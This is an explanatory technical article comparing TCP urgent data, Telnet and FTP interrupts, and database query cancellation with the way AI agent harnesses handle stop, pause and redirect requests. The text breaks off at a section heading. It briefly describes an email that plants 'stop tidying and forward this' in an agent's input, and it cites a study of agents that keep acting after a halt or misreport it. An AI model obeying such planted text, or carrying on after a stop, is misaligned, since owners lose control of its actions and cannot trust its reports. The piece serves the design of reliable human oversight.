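# Should a stop or pause request to an AI agent overtake its queued actions? TCP urgent data and agent interrupts compared

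## Stops, queues and channels: the terms of the question

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, open web pages or delete email. Agents often work on one task for minutes or hours, usually with some actions under way and others waiting. A person watching may want the agent to stop, pause or do something different. Someone must decide beforehand whether that request goes ahead of the waiting actions, and what happens to an action that has already begun. Network engineers dealt with an older form of this problem in TCP, the protocol that carries email and much of the web. Many programmers take TCP's "urgent pointer" for a way to send data ahead of the queue.

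### One cycle of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. The program that turns the text into actions is called the harness, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 decisions that the builder of a harness has to make. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, which is a request to carry out an action, the harness checks whether the call may run, runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with text alone.

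Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a request to fix some failing tests through the cycle. The model first calls for a test run, which shows three failures. It then calls for the contents of two files, then for an edit and another test run, and finally reports in plain text that the tests pass. A larger task can chain dozens of calls. A run is everything an agent does between receiving a task and handing control back. Vendors often say "turn", but they disagree about its length. For Anthropic a turn is one trip round the cycle, while OpenAI's *Running agents* counts a whole run as one turn.

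When one reply contains several tool calls, the harness has to choose how to order them. Anthropic's developer guide *Parallel tool use* allows it to run them together, one after another, or in some mixture. Anthropic's agent toolkit can run read-only tools at the same time, but it runs tools that change something one by one so that they don't collide. In a harness like that, most reads start immediately, so the calls waiting in line are mostly edits, deletions and shell commands, the ones a person would most want to stop before they run.

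Every call must also have a result. If a call never ran, Anthropic has the harness return an error as its result, with a short explanation, such as that the call before it failed. All the results go back in one message, ahead of any text in that message. The model can't read a person's words halfway through a batch of its own calls, because it receives nothing until every call has a result. So only the harness can let a stop or pause request overtake the waiting calls.

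### A mailbox with one call running and three waiting

Suppose a person asks an agent to tidy a mailbox. After reading the folders, the model replies with four calls: archive 600 old newsletters, delete everything in the Promotions folder, unsubscribe from nine mailing lists, and delete all mail older than five years. The harness runs them one at a time. The archiving has started but not finished, so it is a running call. The other three are queued calls, which the model has requested but the harness has not started. Now the person remembers that Promotions holds receipts, and types a message. The harness could handle that message in several ways.

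- It could act at once and abort the archiving, that is, break it off before it finishes. Perhaps 250 newsletters have moved and 350 have not.
- It could let the archiving finish and look for messages before starting the next call. If it then drops the queued calls, Promotions survives, and so does the old mail.
- It could work through all four calls and add the message to the next model request. The model then reads about the receipts together with the news that the deletion succeeded.
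- It could hold the message until the run ends, by which time the model may have requested several more batches of deletions.

These look much the same to the user, because the text box accepts the message in every case. Products also differ in their defaults. GitHub's *steering and queueing* documents a toolkit for building agents that can deliver a message before the next model request or after the current run, and the default is after the run. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes the opposite default, in which new messages go into the active work. Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code* describes three choices under one Send button: queue the message, have the agent yield after the current tool finishes, or cancel the current request and send the message.

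None of these undoes completed actions, as Microsoft warns in the case of stopping a request. VS Code can restore workspace files from a checkpoint, but this does not reverse changes to outside services, which for most people include their mailbox.

### Stop, pause and redirect

A stop is a request to end the run and start nothing more. Joshi makes this testable by requiring that, once the harness has accepted a stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model. Joshi treats what happens to a call that is already running as a separate choice.

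A pause is a request to start no new actions for now, while keeping the queue and the state so that work can resume. *Pause and Resume*, part of the documentation for the open-source coding agent OpenHands, demonstrates this with a short program. The program tells an agent to write the numbers from 100 down to 1 into a file, pauses it after two seconds, sends it a new message and resumes it. OpenAI also treats a run that is waiting for a person's approval as paused, and says it should continue from its saved state rather than start over as a new task.

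A redirect, which some products call steering, changes what a run should do without ending it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of web-browsing agents that users interrupt mid-task, sorts such interruptions into additions, revisions and retractions. In the mailbox, "also flag unpaid bills" would be an addition, "archive Promotions, don't delete it" a revision, and "leave Promotions alone" a retraction.

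The wording of a message is a poor guide to whether it is a stop, a pause or a redirect. In the OpenHands demonstration, the message that arrives during the pause begins "Actually, stop working on countdown.txt" and then asks for a different file, which makes it a redirect. Similarly, according to the Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, the SIGSTOP signal stops a program and SIGCONT lets it continue, so what Linux calls a stop is a pause.

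The requests also differ in what they do to the work in hand:

| Request | Queued calls | Running call | The model's next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Never start | Finishes, or the harness aborts it | None, because the run ends |
| Pause | Keep their place | Finishes, or the harness suspends it | Waits until the run resumes |
| Redirect | Start or not, depending on the product | Usually finishes | Takes the new message into account |

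Queued calls are the easiest to stop, because they are entries in a list that the harness keeps, and dropping one leaves nothing half done by that call. The harness only partly controls a running call, since the work may be going on in another program or on a mail company's server. Interrupting a running call is harmless only at a safe point, a moment when nothing is half changed. The harness can prevent the model's next decision by sending it no further request, or try to influence that decision by adding the person's words to the next request. The second kind of control is much weaker, because the outcome depends on how the model responds.

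The person also needs an acknowledgement, meaning a reply that reports what the stop did and not only that the request arrived. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, documentation for an open-source agent that people can reach through chat apps, explains that a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the work stopped, whereas an authorised stop command takes a separate cancellation path and reports the actual outcome. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a guide to the agent framework Eino, distinguishes three outcomes of a cancellation request. The cancellation may work, it may wait too long for a safe point and turn into an immediate abort, or it may come after the agent has finished.

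### Separate, first, obeyed

A message travels in-band when it goes through the same ordered stream as the ordinary data or conversation and the receiver reads it in turn. It travels out-of-band when it has its own path. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines "out-of-band" only by this separateness. An out-of-band channel can therefore be slower than the network it serves, as in the glossary's example of sending encryption keys by post for use in Internet devices.

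Some programming textbooks nevertheless build priority into the definition, and in casual use the term often suggests urgency. Priority is a different property. A request pre-empts others when the receiver handles it before items that were already waiting, whether it arrives on a separate path or a shared one. A third property is whether the receiver must do what the request says. A message can have any one of these properties without the other two.

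A Linux signal is a short notice that the operating system delivers to a program outside the program's ordinary input. This separate delivery doesn't guarantee that the program will act on the signal. The program can ignore most signals or block them, which leaves them pending until it lifts the block. The Linux man-pages don't specify the order in which several pending standard signals are delivered. By default, a program ignores SIGURG, the signal for an urgent condition on a network connection. The only signals a program can't block or ignore are SIGKILL, which ends it, and SIGSTOP, which pauses it.

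A message can get priority without a separate channel. In CloudWeGo's sample chat service, every message goes into one buffer, and a sorting step puts messages that begin with an exclamation mark ahead of the rest. The agent receives these urgent messages first, but as ordinary user messages, and the sorting does not ensure that a language model will follow them.

The old American telephone network is the standard example of a system that obeyed a signal without giving it a separate channel or letting it overtake other traffic. The network carried control signals and speech on the same line, and CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, uses it to explain in-band signalling. The best-known signal was a 2600-hertz tone, which indicated to the switching equipment that a long-distance line was free. The tone arrived in sequence with everything else on the line, and the equipment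 acted on it whoever had made it, including callers with a whistle.

CERT.at connects this to a wider security problem, in which a system treats data as instructions, and which takes a new form with language models. In the mailbox agent's case, an email containing the words "stop tidying and forward this" reaches the model in the same stream of text as the owner's own messages. A separate path that only the owner can use would help even if it were no faster, because the harness could identify any request on it as the owner's.

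Writers on agents draw the line between channels in different places. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment that delivers the same halt either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation. It calls only the first "in-band". In the wider sense both are in-band, because either way the model reads the halt as text, and whether the agent stops depends on the model's response. The experiment also scores whether the agent ran any further command after the halt separately from whether its final message mentioned the halt. An agent could stop without mentioning the halt, or report it accurately after carrying on.

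Two of the properties may still not be enough. Eino's cancel function is separate from the conversation, and it binds the agent because the framework enforces it without relying on the model to comply. But one of the modes that CloudWeGo lists waits until all current tool calls and their side effects are complete. If all four mailbox calls count as current, this stop would take effect every time, but only after the receipts were gone.

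Giving an agent an "out-of-band stop" therefore leaves most of the design undecided. When a person sends a stop, a pause or a redirect while one call is running and others are queued, should the harness handle it before the queued calls? Should it also abort the running call? Should the request bind the agent regardless of how the model interprets it? And when does putting the request first do more harm than letting it wait? An abort can leave a mailbox half sorted, and a redirect that clears the queue can discard work that nobody objected to.

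## TCP urgent data: what it specifies and how implementations differ

TCP's specification lets a sender warn the receiving program early that urgent data is coming, but the urgent bytes stay in order in the data stream. As specified, urgent data is therefore a weaker precedent than its name suggests for a stop request that overtakes queued actions. Most operating systems depart from the specification and take one byte out of the stream.

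### The flag, the pointer and urgent mode

TCP gives each program an ordered stream of bytes. The sending computer numbers every byte and sends the stream in pieces called segments, and the receiving computer uses the numbers to put them back in order. The bytes then wait in a buffer until the program reads them. If the buffer fills up, the receiving computer tells the sender it has no room, and the sender waits to send more. This is called flow control.

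The original specification is *Transmission Control Protocol* (1981), edited by Jon Postel and known as RFC 793. It gives every segment a one-bit URG flag and a 16-bit urgent pointer. When the sender sets the flag, the receiver adds the pointer's value to the sequence number of the segment's first byte. The sum marks where the urgent data ends in the stream, but the specification provides no way to mark where it begins.

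Suppose a program has fallen behind in its reading:

1. The program has read everything before byte 5,000. Bytes 5,000 to 5,899 have arrived as ordinary data and are waiting in the buffer.
2. The sender writes 100 more bytes and marks them urgent. They travel in a segment that starts at byte 5,900, with the URG flag set and the number 100 in the pointer field.
3. The receiving computer adds the two numbers and gets 6,000. The program has not read that far, so the computer tells it to enter "urgent mode".
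4. The program reads on from byte 5,000. When it has read everything before byte 6,000, the computer tells it to go back to normal mode.

In the third step all 1,000 unread bytes become urgent, including the 900 that were ordinary when they arrived. *On the Implementation of the TCP Urgent Mechanism* (RFC 6093; Gont and Yourtchenko, 2011) points out this consequence. It stresses that the mechanism "is NOT a mechanism for sending 'out-of-band' data", and that the receiving computer should deliver urgent data "in-line", in its ordinary position. The pointer marks a point in the stream that the program should reach quickly, but the program can't skip the bytes before it.

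The notice of urgent data can get ahead of queued data. A computer with a full buffer refuses further data, but under RFC 793 it must still process the URG flag on incoming segments. *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (Eddy, 2022), the current standard, keeps that rule. RFC 1122, a 1989 list of requirements for internet hosts, adds that the computer must notify the program without waiting to be asked. According to the relevant passage, reprinted in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *4.2.2.4 Urgent Pointer*, this lets control commands reach a program whose input buffers are full of unprocessed data. The passage calls the notice "out-of-band", in quotation marks, so the loose use of that term has some basis in the standards.

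In the model Eddy describes, the sending TCP handles a program's send requests in the order they arrive, even when some are marked urgent. A program that wants its data sent promptly can set a separate flag, called push. A program cannot send an urgent indication without at least one byte of data.

RFC 793 also doesn't specify what a program should do in urgent mode, beyond the general idea that it will deal with the urgent data quickly. TCP permits the program either to process the 900 waiting bytes faster or to discard them to get to the end. If the mailbox agent's queued calls were bytes ahead of an urgent message about the receipts, a program taking the first approach would delete Promotions quickly to reach the message, while one taking the second would discard the deletion call without reading it.

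### One byte too far

For thirty years, the specifications were inconsistent about where the urgent pointer points. Page 17 of RFC 793 puts it on the byte after the urgent data, but page 56, which describes how a sender sets it, puts it on the last urgent byte. RFC 1011, a 1987 overview of internet protocols, states that "Page 17 is wrong", and RFC 1122 made the page 56 definition official in 1989.

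Take a stream of four bytes, `a`, `b`, `!` and `c`, in which `!` means stop. The sender numbers them 1,000 to 1,003 and sends them in one segment. The stop is byte 1,002. Under page 17 the pointer has to indicate byte 1,003, so the field contains 3. Under RFC 1122 it has to indicate byte 1,002, so the field contains 2. Now suppose that the receiving computer, like many real ones, treats a single byte as urgent and takes it out of the stream:

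| Sender's reading | Pointer field | Receiver's reading | Byte taken out | Ordinary stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 17 | 3 | Page 17 | `!` | `a b c` |
| Page 17 | 3 | RFC 1122 | `c` | `a b !` |
| RFC 1122 | 2 | RFC 1122 | `!` | `a b c` |
| RFC 1122 | 2 | Page 17 | `b` | `a ! c` |

Either reading works if both ends use the same one. If they don't, the receiving program gets an ordinary byte as its urgent message, and the stop request arrives in the ordinary data, where the program may not be looking for it. Holgate (2011), in *Out of band data, TCP Urgent mode and overlapped I/O*, describes this problem from a Windows network programmer's standpoint, noting that the ordinary stream contains the urgent byte and is missing one of its own.

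The outcome in the second row would be worse if the sender had written nothing after `!`. A receiver that follows RFC 1122 would then wait for byte 1,003, which has not been written and may never be. This could easily happen with a stop request, since a stop is often the last thing a person sends.

Leaving the data in line makes the disagreement much less harmful. The two ends still place the mark one byte apart, but no byte goes missing, and a program that reads the whole stream finds the `!` in its proper place.

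Gont and Yourtchenko found that all the popular implementations they could test still followed the original wording of page 17 more than twenty years after RFC 1122 corrected it. They saw no functional advantage in either reading, so they changed the standard to match the software.

### What eight systems do with the urgent byte

The appendix to RFC 6093 surveys eight systems. All eight put the pointer on the byte after the urgent data, but they differ in what happens next, and the survey leaves some cells blank:

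| System | Default place of urgent data | Amount treated as urgent | Switch to the RFC 1122 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD 8.0, NetBSD 5.0.1, OpenBSD 4.2 | Outside the stream | One byte | None |
| Linux 2.6.15 | Outside the stream | One byte | Yes, for incoming segments only |
| Cisco IOS 12.2 and 12.4 | In line | Not reported | Not reported |
| Windows 2000, Service Pack 4 | In line, in one test | Not reported | Yes |
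| Windows 2008 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Windows 95 | Not reported | One byte | Yes |

The table covers old versions, so it is better evidence of how far implementations had diverged by 2011 than of what any current system does. Gont and Yourtchenko state that virtually all implementations remove the last byte of urgent data from the stream by default, and a program has to ask for it separately with a special option on its read request. They call this default behaviour "broken". Most systems offer a setting, SO_OOBINLINE, that a program can apply to its connection to keep the byte in the stream.

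The one-byte limit conflicts with the standard too, because RFC 1122 requires TCP to support urgent data of any length. If a program sends the word STOP as urgent data, the receiver takes out the P and leaves STO among the ordinary bytes. Microsoft warns Windows programmers about this in a support article on longer urgent messages.

Systems that take the urgent byte out of the data stream usually keep it in a one-byte buffer, so a second urgent byte overwrites the first if the program has not yet read it. If a person sends an urgent "stop" and then an urgent "pause", each encoded as one byte, a slow program may see only the pause. Some implementations avoid this by queueing urgent bytes, but a few of those set no limit on the queue, so an attacker can exhaust the machine's memory by sending urgent bytes that no program reads.

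Linux has a setting, tcp_stdurg, that is supposed to switch the system to the RFC 1122 reading. It changes how Linux interprets incoming pointers but not how it writes outgoing ones. If an administrator turns it on and two programs on the same machine exchange the four-byte stream, the sender puts 3 in the field, as page 17 requires, and the receiver takes out `c`. Gont and Yourtchenko note that an application may then be unable to work with another copy of itself.

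Sources differ on how Windows handles urgent data. In the survey, a test program compiled with Cygwin, a toolkit for running Unix software on Windows, received urgent data in line by default on Windows 2000. Microsoft's documentation for Windows Sockets, the system's networking interface, describes the opposite default, in which Windows removes the data from the stream and leaves a gap. Cygwin may explain the difference, but the survey doesn't say so. According to Holgate, the documentation also doesn't make clear whether Windows keeps a second urgent byte or loses one of the two, but Windows kept both in Holgate's tests.

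Holgate found a more serious problem for programs that use overlapped I/O, the Windows method of starting many reads and collecting the results later. When the in-line setting is off, Windows removes the urgent byte from the stream. When it is on, the byte stays in place, but the program is never notified that urgent data has arrived. TCP's designers intended programs to get both an early notice and the data in its proper place, but a program using overlapped I/O can get only one of them at a time.

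### Firewalls that clear the flag

Even if two computers handle urgent data the same way, an urgent notice may not get across the network between them. In 2001 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published a way of using urgent data to evade intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for signs of attack. The method works because systems disagree about whether to remove urgent data from the normal stream. Suppose a monitor is searching for the word `attack`, and the sender transmits `attxack` with the `x` marked urgent. A monitor that leaves urgent data in the stream finds no match, but the target computer removes the `x` and passes `attack` to its program.

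Some firewalls responded by clearing the URG flag and setting the urgent pointer to zero on all traffic passing through them. Gont and Yourtchenko name the Cisco PIX as an example. The urgent byte then arrives as ordinary data, and the receiving program gets no notice of it. This helps the monitor because every computer now receives the same stream. But a program that relied on the notice to interrupt its work now reads the stop request only after the data ahead of it, and neither end gets an error message.

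TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, protects the content of a TCP connection but none of the fields in TCP's own header, according to Eddy's survey of security measures. A firewall can therefore clear the urgent flag on an encrypted connection even though it can't read the traffic.

### The advice, and the standard since 2022

Gont and Yourtchenko concluded that new applications should not use the urgent mechanism, but that TCP implementations must still support it for older applications such as Telnet and FTP. Any application that still uses it must turn on the in-line setting, and its designers must make sure it works correctly even if a firewall clears the flag. The urgent notice can therefore make a stop faster, but the program must still be able to stop without it.

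Similarly, the next version of Holgate's own networking library was to leave urgent data off by default and abort any connection on which it appeared.

RFC 9293 replaced both RFC 793 and RFC 6093 in August 2022 and kept the main decisions: new applications should not use urgent data, every implementation must support urgent data of any length, and the pointer must indicate the byte after the urgent data. The description of the sender, formerly on page 56 of RFC 793, now agrees with this pointer rule. During the review of a draft, a member of the group that approves internet standards asked what would happen to the contrary ruling in RFC 1011. Eddy (2021) replied on the working group's mailing list that the RFC 6093 survey had found that most implementations never followed that ruling. Eddy wrote that they had handled the pointer "differently (and incompatibly)", which was why, under the standard,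 applications should not rely on it.

RFC 9293's section on urgent information omits two of the clearest statements in RFC 6093, the emphatic denial that the mechanism is out-of-band and the requirement to use the in-line setting. Eddy does not appear to have intended a change of meaning. RFC 9293 still describes urgent data as a stretch of the stream with a marked end, and its model of a read request returns urgent data in sequence. It also recommends the documents it replaced for their explanations. But a programmer who reads only RFC 9293 will not find the sentence that rules out the common misunderstanding that urgent data is out-of-band.

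The new text is also unclear about whether TCP notifies the program of every urgent update, which matters for repeated stops. Under one passage, TCP must notify the program whenever the urgent pointer advances. Under another, TCP does not signal again if the program is already in urgent mode for the same continuous run of urgent data, and a third describes such an update as invisible to the program. A sender who marks two messages urgent in quick succession therefore can't count on two notices, and can't withdraw the first notice because the pointer never moves backwards.

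### Does out-of-band data have to come first?

A popular reference article on out-of-band data states that priority is neither an essential nor a necessarily desirable feature of it, and that TCP implementations vary greatly in how they treat its urgency. It cites only Holgate's 2011 article, which does not make that argument. The only support there for "not essential" is that Holgate introduces out-of-band data as "often a way for some data to jump ahead of the normal stream", which allows for exceptions, and that the basic definition, a separate logical channel beside the main stream, doesn't mention priority. Nothing in Holgate's article supports "not necessarily desirable". The article does document large differences between implementations, but they concern which byte a system treats as urgent, how many urgent bytes it accepts and whether it loses any.

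W. Richard Stevens takes nearly the opposite position in *UNIX Network Programming*. The chapter that appears online as O'Reilly's *Out-of-Band Data* explains that when one end of a connection wants to tell the other something quickly, the notice goes out before any ordinary data already queued for sending, and regardless of flow control. Out-of-band data therefore has higher priority than normal data. This is the general concept, and Stevens's next sentence, which begins with "Unfortunately," turns to how it works in practice.

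Part of the disagreement is about which queue urgent data is supposed to overtake. Stevens means the data waiting at the sender. TCP as specified doesn't let urgent data overtake that queue, because it takes requests to send in order. Many systems do let it overtake unread data at the receiver. On Windows, according to Microsoft, a program can ask for the urgent data at any time and it "jumps the queue" of unread bytes. This helps when the receiving program is slow, but not when the urgent byte is still at the sender, stuck behind a large file. The receiver may then get the notice early and still wait a long time for the byte itself.

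Microsoft's support article on longer urgent messages is better evidence for the claim than Holgate. Its sample program opens two ordinary TCP connections, one for urgent data and one for the rest. Because a separate connection doesn't give urgent data priority by itself, the programmer has to run the urgent connection in its own thread, a part of the program that works independently, and have this thread block the other one whenever urgent data arrives. Holgate also recommends a separate control connection as the better way to get real out-of-band communication over TCP. The claim is therefore correct about "not essential", and it agrees with Shirey's definition.

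The same sample shows why priority might be unwelcome. The program treats capital letters as urgent, and the tester types `aBcDeFgHi` while the server is still starting up. The server then prints B, D, F and H, followed by a, c, e, g and i, so the original order is lost. According to a comment in the code, the ordinary thread may also wait indefinitely if urgent data keeps arriving, unless the programmer limits the wait.

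For a stop, the lost order can matter more than the delay. Suppose that B means "cancel what I have just sent" and refers to a. The server handles B first, finds nothing to cancel, and then carries out a. A stop that overtakes the queue therefore needs a record of its original position, so that the receiver can tell the items it was meant to cancel from those sent afterwards. Windows keeps such a record for TCP by marking the position from which it took the urgent byte, and Microsoft suggests that a program could use the mark to discard everything up to that point. TCP as specified needs no separate record, because only the notice travels ahead. The urgent byte stays where the sender put it, so its position still separates earlier data from later data.

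## Stop commands in Telnet, FTP and databases

TCP's urgent notice doesn't specify what the sender wants done or what should happen to data already queued. Telnet, an early protocol for using a remote computer from a terminal, had to add rules for both. FTP and database systems later also needed a reply showing the sender whether the stop had come in time.

### How a Telnet stop gets past a full buffer

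On a computer with its own terminal, the Break or Attention key reaches the operating system whatever the running program is doing. *Telnet Protocol Specification* (Postel and Reynolds, 1983) explains that this may fail over a network because flow control can hold the keypress in a buffer, perhaps on the user's own machine, behind everything the user typed earlier. The problem is worst when the user most needs a stop, because a program stuck in a loop reads no input, so the buffers fill up and stay full.

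Telnet sends its commands in the same stream as the typed text. Each command begins with a byte of value 255, which means "interpret as command", followed by a byte that identifies the command. The stop command is 244, Interrupt Process. It may suspend, interrupt, abort or terminate the program, depending on what the server offers its local users, so a user on an unfamiliar system can't be sure whether it will stop the program or pause it. A system with no such function may ignore the command, unless another protocol built on Telnet requires it.

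To make sure that Interrupt Process gets through, the user's computer follows it with a signal called Synch. This consists of another command, the Data Mark, sent as TCP urgent data. Suppose a user has pasted a long script into a remote session, an early line of it loops forever, and the remaining lines have filled the buffers:

1. The user presses the interrupt key. The Telnet program on the user's computer adds Interrupt Process and an urgent Data Mark to the end of the stream, behind the unread script.
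2. The urgent notice is not subject to flow control, so it reaches the server ahead of both commands.
3. The server's Telnet program scans the stream and throws away the script as it goes. This makes room in the buffer, and the rest of the stream can arrive.
4. The server finds Interrupt Process and interrupts the looping program.
5. The server reaches the Data Mark and returns to ordinary reading. Anything the user typed after pressing the key is still there.

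The stop keeps its place in the stream but takes effect early because the server discards the work ahead of it. The Data Mark shows where the discarding must end. In the mailbox example, this would mean aborting the archiving and dropping the three queued calls, but keeping any request the owner made after the stop.

TCP may merge urgent notices sent in quick succession, so the server relies on the Data Marks instead of counting notices. If TCP reports the end of urgent data before the server has found a Data Mark, the server keeps scanning until it finds one. If TCP reports more urgent data after a Data Mark, there must have been another Synch, so the server keeps scanning until it finds the next mark.

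A firewall that clears the urgent flag stops this mechanism from working without breaking the connection. A Data Mark has no effect outside urgent mode, so the server reads the script in order and reaches Interrupt Process last, if at all.

### What the purge keeps

While it scans, the server discards ordinary text but still obeys the Telnet commands it finds. Besides Interrupt Process, these include Abort Output, which lets a program finish without showing the rest of its output, and Are You There, which checks that the system is still running. The server also obeys any signals defined at its own site, if doing so doesn't delay the scan. Postel and Reynolds exclude Erase Character and Erase Line, which edit text the user has just typed, presumably because the server has already discarded that text.

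The purge leaves some commands in place, including those by which the two ends agree on options such as the character set. A command that changes how the receiver should read the data has to appear in the stream at the exact point where the change takes effect. If the user's computer announced a new character set halfway through the script and the purge removed that announcement, the server would keep using the old set and misread everything the user typed from then on.

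An agent's queue can also mix work and settings. Suppose the mailbox owner has typed "never delete anything from my accountant", and this message is waiting behind the four calls when the owner presses stop. A harness that empties the whole queue loses the restriction along with the deletions, and the next run starts without it. Under Telnet's rule, the harness would drop the calls and keep the message.

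Output on its way to the user needs clearing too, because pages of it may already be in transit when the program stops. RFC 1123, a 1989 list of requirements for internet applications, describes two ways to do this. The server can send a Synch back to the user, which clears the output. Or the user's computer can send a "timing mark" request right after Interrupt Process and discard all output until the reply arrives. The server handles the request after the interrupt, so the reply should fall at the right place in the output. RFC 1123 doesn't choose between the two, because many servers of the time departed from the Telnet standards. It suggests giving the user a setting.

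Postel and Reynolds also considered protocols that run on top of Telnet and have their own stop command. In their example, a user sends the text `STOP`, but the server is too busy with other commands to read it. The user's system should instead send Interrupt Process, then the Synch, and only then `STOP`. If `STOP` came before the Data Mark, the server's Telnet program would discard it as ordinary text. The urgent notice alerts that Telnet program and Interrupt Process alerts the program above it, so a stop that has to pass through two layers needs a signal for each.

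### Aborting an FTP transfer

FTP, the File Transfer Protocol, is one of the protocols built on Telnet. It uses a control connection for commands and replies, which are sent in Telnet's format, and a data connection for files (Postel and Reynolds, 1985, *File Transfer Protocol*). To stop a transfer, the user sends the command ABOR on the control connection, where it doesn't have to wait behind the file.

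FTP sends ABOR on a separate connection from the file data, but some servers couldn't monitor both connections at once and would not detect an ABOR while sending a file. For these servers, the specification, as reprinted in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, tentatively recommends sending Interrupt Process, then Synch, then ABOR, as in the Telnet example. Even with the separate connection, the urgent signal was needed to make these servers check for the ABOR.

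What FTP adds to Telnet is a proper answer. SmartFTP's *What is the ABOR command?* sets out two cases:

- If the transfer has already finished, there is nothing to abort. The server closes the data connection if it is still open and replies with code 226, which means that it has processed the ABOR successfully.
- If the transfer is still running, the server breaks it off, closes the data connection and replies with code 426, which means that the transfer ended abnormally. A 226 for the ABOR itself then follows.

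A client that checks only for the 226 reply will report success in both cases, even though in one of them the whole file had already been transferred. Only the 426 reply shows whether the abort interrupted the transfer. Neither reply includes the number of bytes transferred, so a user who aborts an upload has to check separately what is left on the server.

### Three ways to cancel a database query

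A database client sends a query over a connection and waits, sometimes for minutes, while the server runs it. Three widely used database systems let the client cancel the query in quite different ways.

**PostgreSQL.** According to the manual for PostgreSQL 18, the current version of this open-source database, the client opens a second connection just for the cancel request. The server process running the query doesn't watch its own connection for new messages, because constant checking would slow every query for the sake of a rare event. The request contains that process's number and a secret key, which the client received when it first connected. If they match, the server sends the process an operating-system signal that aborts the current query.

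The key prevents strangers from cancelling other people's queries, since any program that can reach the server can open a second connection. Also for security reasons, the server sends no direct reply to the request. It processes the request and closes the second connection, whether or not the cancel had any effect. The client must keep waiting on the first connection, where it gets either an error message or an ordinary result. According to the manual, a cancel "simply improves the odds" that the query will end soon and that it will end in an error.

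*ctrl c in psql gives me the heebie jeebies*, a post by the PostgreSQL hosting company Neon, describes what a user sees at the command line after pressing Ctrl-C. The screen shows `Cancel request sent`, followed shortly by an error message that the server is cancelling the statement. Only the error is an acknowledgement in the sense used here, because the first line would appear even if the query had already succeeded.

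**SQL Server** receives stop requests over the connection that is already open. According to Microsoft's *Attention*, the client sends a special message called an attention, then must keep reading until the server acknowledges it. Microsoft calls the attention out-of-band data, but the client must first finish any packet it is sending. Microsoft's *Done and Attention Tokens* uses "out-of-band" to mean that the signal can be sent even in the middle of sending or processing a message. The two statements are consistent if a message can span several packets and the attention can go between them.

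In the example in Microsoft's *Out-of-Band Attention Signal*, a client requests the names and numbers of all employees, then interrupts after the first rows arrive. Because more rows may already be on the way, the client reads and discards everything until it finds the acknowledgement, a single bit in the token that marks the end of a response. If the network library doesn't support the out-of-band write, the client does the same but keeps data about the state of the session, much as Telnet makes an exception for its option commands.

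Both ends of the connection have to be able to handle an attention. According to the documentation for a SQL Server driver, Docs.rs' *mssql-codec 0.12.0*, the driver separates the reading half of its connection from the writing half so that it can send an attention while it is blocked waiting for results, which is when a user is likely to want one. An agent harness that only waits for a tool to return can't do the equivalent.

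Microsoft's *Timer Events* describes an optional timer that limits how long a client waits for a cancellation to be acknowledged. A client that uses the timer must close the connection when the time runs out.

**Oracle.** Oracle calls its stop command a break. According to an Oracle support note quoted in a blog post on a Chinese database site (DBA闲思杂想录, 2022), a break can go either in the normal data stream or as a separate message. The separate message is much faster and uses TCP urgent data. This is still the default in Oracle's current documentation, *Database Net Services Reference* (SV, Williams and Jashnani, 2025), although the TCP standard advises new applications to avoid urgent data.

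As a result, equipment between the client and the server can make a stop fail. An April 2020 message to an Oracle mailing list discusses a network that mishandled urgent packets. Older Oracle clients connected to the database normally over this network and would have failed only when somebody pressed Ctrl-C. The newer client, version 19c, failed immediately because it tests the path for urgent data each time it connects. The older clients had the worse problem, because their users wouldn't have discovered that the stop didn't work until they needed it, although the 19c failure probably looked like a fault in the new version to the people affected.

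An administrator can turn off the test, or turn off urgent breaks altogether. Turning off only the test restores the older behaviour, in which the connection works but a stop may fail. A third setting limits how long either end waits for a break to complete before closing the connection. It has no default value, and SV and colleagues recommend setting it to avoid waiting indefinitely.

| | PostgreSQL | SQL Server | Oracle |
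|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the cancel | A second connection | The same connection, between packets | The same connection, as urgent data or in the normal stream |
| How the client learns the outcome | From the query's own result or error | From an acknowledgement in the response stream | Both ends wait for the break to complete |
| If the cancel gets stuck | The client keeps waiting for the query | The client closes the connection, if it uses the timer | Either end closes the connection, if an administrator has set a limit |

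### When a late cancel hits the next query

PostgreSQL's manual mentions that a cancel may arrive after the query has finished, and gives the harmless version, in which it has no effect. A worse version follows from the same rules. The process number and key in a cancel request identify the session, and nothing in the request identifies the query. Suppose a client runs query A and then query B:

1. The client sends A. The user decides to cancel it, and the client sends a cancel request on a second connection.
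2. A finishes before the request arrives, and the client receives its result.
3. The client sends B on the first connection.
4. The cancel request arrives. The key matches, so the server aborts the query now running in that session, which is B.

The user now has the result of a query they wanted to stop and an error from one they wanted to run. Programs often reuse a pool of open connections for one task after another, so B may belong to somebody else. The server closes the second connection only after processing the stop request, so a client can make the accident less likely by waiting for that connection to close before sending B.

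SQL Server avoids the problem by making the client wait for an acknowledgement before it sends another command. Microsoft's *Sent Attention State* describes this in an older version of the protocol. After sending an attention to cancel a command, the client discards whatever it receives until the acknowledgement arrives. If the command finishes just before the attention reaches the server, the client reads past the end of the response until it finds the acknowledgement. It hasn't sent the next command yet, so the attention can't cancel that one by mistake. However, a slow acknowledgement delays all later work on that connection.

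An agent can have the same race. Suppose the mailbox owner sees that the agent is deleting Promotions and presses a button to cancel the current call. By the time the request reaches the harness, the deletion has finished and the agent is unsubscribing from mailing lists. The harness aborts the unsubscribing instead and reports that it has cancelled the call, so the owner reasonably believes the receipts are safe.

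SQL Server's client waits for an acknowledgement after it sends a cancel. For an agent, this remedy would require the harness to start nothing new while a cancel is on its way, but the harness can't know about a cancel it hasn't received. A better remedy is to identify the call in the request. The harness could then reply that the deletion had already finished, much as an FTP server does, and leave the unsubscribing alone. A request to stop the whole run has less need to identify a call, because it applies to whichever one is running. It should still identify the run, or a late stop could end the owner's next task.

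### Why a database can abort safely and an email can't

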